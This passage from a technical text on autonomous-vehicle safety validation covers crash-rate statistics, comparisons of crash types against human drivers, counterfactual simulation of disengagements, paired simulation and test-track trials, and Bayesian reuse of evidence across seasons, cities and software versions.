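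Comparisons with human drivers require similar distances. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many freeway miles would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Showing a 25% reduction in police-reported crashes takes 21 to 75 million miles, depending on the city, and showing the same reduction in fatal crashes takes 8.4 to 21.4 billion. Showing a 75% reduction in fatal crashes takes 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles.

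A forecast can be tested much sooner against less serious crashes. Waymo has had about 180 injury crashes, so the random error in their rate is about 15% either way, which is small enough to check a forecast quite precisely. But a simulation can be right about minor crashes and wrong about fatal ones, because they are often different kinds of crash. On freeways, Scanlon and colleagues found that 45% to 53% of police-reported crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Fatal crashes more often involved pedestrians, single vehicles or vehicles travelling in opposite directions.

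A fairly short driving record can be enough to choose between two models whose forecasts differ greatly. Suppose two forecasts for a deployed car differ by a factor of 40, as the kernel and normalizing-flow estimates did, and that over the miles driven so far one predicts four crashes and the other 0.1. If no crash has occurred, that record is 49 times as likely under the lower forecast. A tester can therefore simulate with several plausible nominal models before driving those miles and note which forecasts the field data could rule out.

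### Checking the mix of crashes

A simulation also predicts what types of crash will happen, and a tester can check that prediction without knowing the mileage. Jang compares driverless crashes with human ones by type, so the study can include companies that do not publish their mileage. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the written descriptions in the federal reports into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers.

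Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it.

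The language model classified the crash type correctly 74% of the time overall. For single-vehicle crashes, its errors would make the estimate understate the true difference. The turning result is less certain because the federal files have no independent field to check it against. The operators also supply the crash descriptions, which may influence the classification. The language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, according to the recorded contact points, the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end calculation.

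Comparing crashes by type is especially useful for checking the traffic model. Front-to-rear collisions account for about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those in its human benchmark, and based on the IIHS data, another driver probably hits the Waymo car in most of them. A simulator whose following cars always brake in time would leave out nearly all of these crashes. It could still predict the right total if it also produced too many crashes at junctions, so a tester who compared only the totals would miss both errors.

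### Disengagements and what would have happened next

A disengagement occurs when a human or the system ends automated driving. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, but their number depends on how cautious the safety driver is. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble will record many disengagements, even in a car that would have handled those situations without intervention.

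Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened without the takeover. The tester starts a simulation from the recorded positions and speeds just before the takeover, lets the driving software continue, and repeats this with different random disturbances. Over M miles, the estimated crash rate is

rate = (actual crashes + Σ_i P(crash | situation i, no takeover)) / M

Suppose safety drivers take over 500 times in a million miles, and each case is simulated repeatedly without the takeover. The car never crashes in 490 of the cases and crashes in 20% of runs in the other ten. The estimate is then two crashes per million miles, plus any that actually happened. Real driving determines how often these situations arise, so the nominal model affects only the last few seconds of each one. But if the simulated drivers nearby reacted better and the crash probability in the ten cases were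 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.5 per million miles.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite earlier work that applied this approach to public-road data and also modelled how other road users might have responded. They warn that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive. The same difficulty arises when a safety monitor brakes automatically, because a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary.

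Logs need to distinguish between types of failure. In one example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log contains only the total of four failures, anywhere from zero to four of them could be missed dangers, so their observed rate could be as high as 8 × 10⁻⁵. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

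### Reconstructed crashes

Testers can also reconstruct real crashes between human drivers and replace one of the drivers with the automated car. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

These figures do not directly give a fatal crash rate. If half of human drivers' fatal crashes fell into each group, the software would avoid 91% of them. The remaining 9% is only part of the software's fatal crash rate, because the sample contains no crashes that a human driver would have avoided but the software would cause. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and the software causes one of a new kind over the same distance. Its total rate would then be 1.09, slightly worse than the human rate.

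A reconstruction also fixes what the other driver did, so it has the same weakness as log replay.

### Pairing simulated and real trials

A more controlled check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and on a test track. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use the term performance gap for the absolute difference between a system's expected performance in simulation and in reality. The signed difference can correct a large simulation study:

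corrected failure probability = simulated failure probability + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 200 paired trials, the real car fails 20 times and the simulated one 16 times, with both failing in 14 of the trials. The real failure rate is then 2 percentage points higher than the simulated one. If 100,000 further simulations give a failure probability of 7.5%, adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 9.5%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The real trials alone would give 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The simulations make the estimate more precise because the real and simulated results usually match in each trial.

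This method is much less helpful for rare failures. If neither the real car nor the simulated one fails in 200 trials, the real failure probability could still be as high as 1.5%. Real trials are more informative if the tester selects dangerous scenarios and weights the results by their likelihood ratios, as in importance sampling. Comparing the paired trials then tests how the car behaves in each scenario, including the effects of real sensors and brakes, but not how often the scenarios occur. The estimate therefore still depends on the nominal model for exposure.

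### Evidence from another season, city or software version

A crash-free record applies to the conditions in which the car was driven. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how much evidence a safe winter provides about the safety of the same software the following summer. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs about the failure probabilities instead of choosing one prior distribution. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

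In the paper's example, an assessor wants to show that the failure probability per scenario in summer is at most 10⁻³. The assessor is already 80% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁴, and equally sure of that bound for winter. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence in the 10⁻³ bound is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. The paper estimates that those winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones.

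Those figures appear to be too high for a worst case. The following prior meets all three conditions.

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0 | just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | just above 10⁻³ | just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

With this prior, the confidence after 200 safe summer scenarios is 82.7%. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises it only to 84.7%, and adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 75.5%. The long winter record makes the row in which the car never fails in winter but is unsafe in summer more probable. An assessor who considers that combination absurd has to add a condition that excludes it, because otherwise a longer safe record can weaken the guarantee.

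Moving to another city can change the crash risk by more than the season does in this example. On freeways, human drivers have 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. A developer could forecast an automated car's crash rate in Atlanta by multiplying its Phoenix rate by about 3.4, the ratio of these figures. This assumes that whatever makes Atlanta more dangerous for human drivers raises the software's crash rate by the same factor. A developer who knows the car's failure probability in each type of situation can make a better forecast by combining those probabilities with measurements of how often each situation occurs in Atlanta.

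Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work, although Salako and Muhammad cite earlier conservative Bayesian studies of modified vehicles. The old version's record has limited value after an update. Suppose the update has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that causes one crash per million miles. More miles with the old version would not change that 10%, but three million miles with the new version without such a crash would reduce it to about 0.55%.

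Salako and Muhammad also describe a way to limit the harm while this evidence accumulates, which an earlier study called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation supports stronger predictions about the next period.

### Crashes that a model does not contain

Investigating individual events can reveal a disturbance missing from the model long before there are enough crashes to test the estimated failure rate. Flight monitoring did this for TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, when it showed pilots doing the opposite of what an instruction was meant to make them do.

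Teoh and colleagues mention a comparable case on the road, in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, which probably made the injuries worse. The lead-car formula and the highway action tables described earlier don't include pedestrians, and a pedestrian model fitted to ordinary crossings would almost never generate this situation. A simulation that ends at the first contact would also leave out the dragging, which was how the Cruise car contributed to the harm.

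A single event shows that a category's rate is not zero, but gives only a rough estimate of it. One crash in n miles is compatible with rates from 0.025/n to 5.6/n crashes per mile. The tester can add the new category with that range and simulate variations of the crash to estimate how often the car would fail in similar situations.
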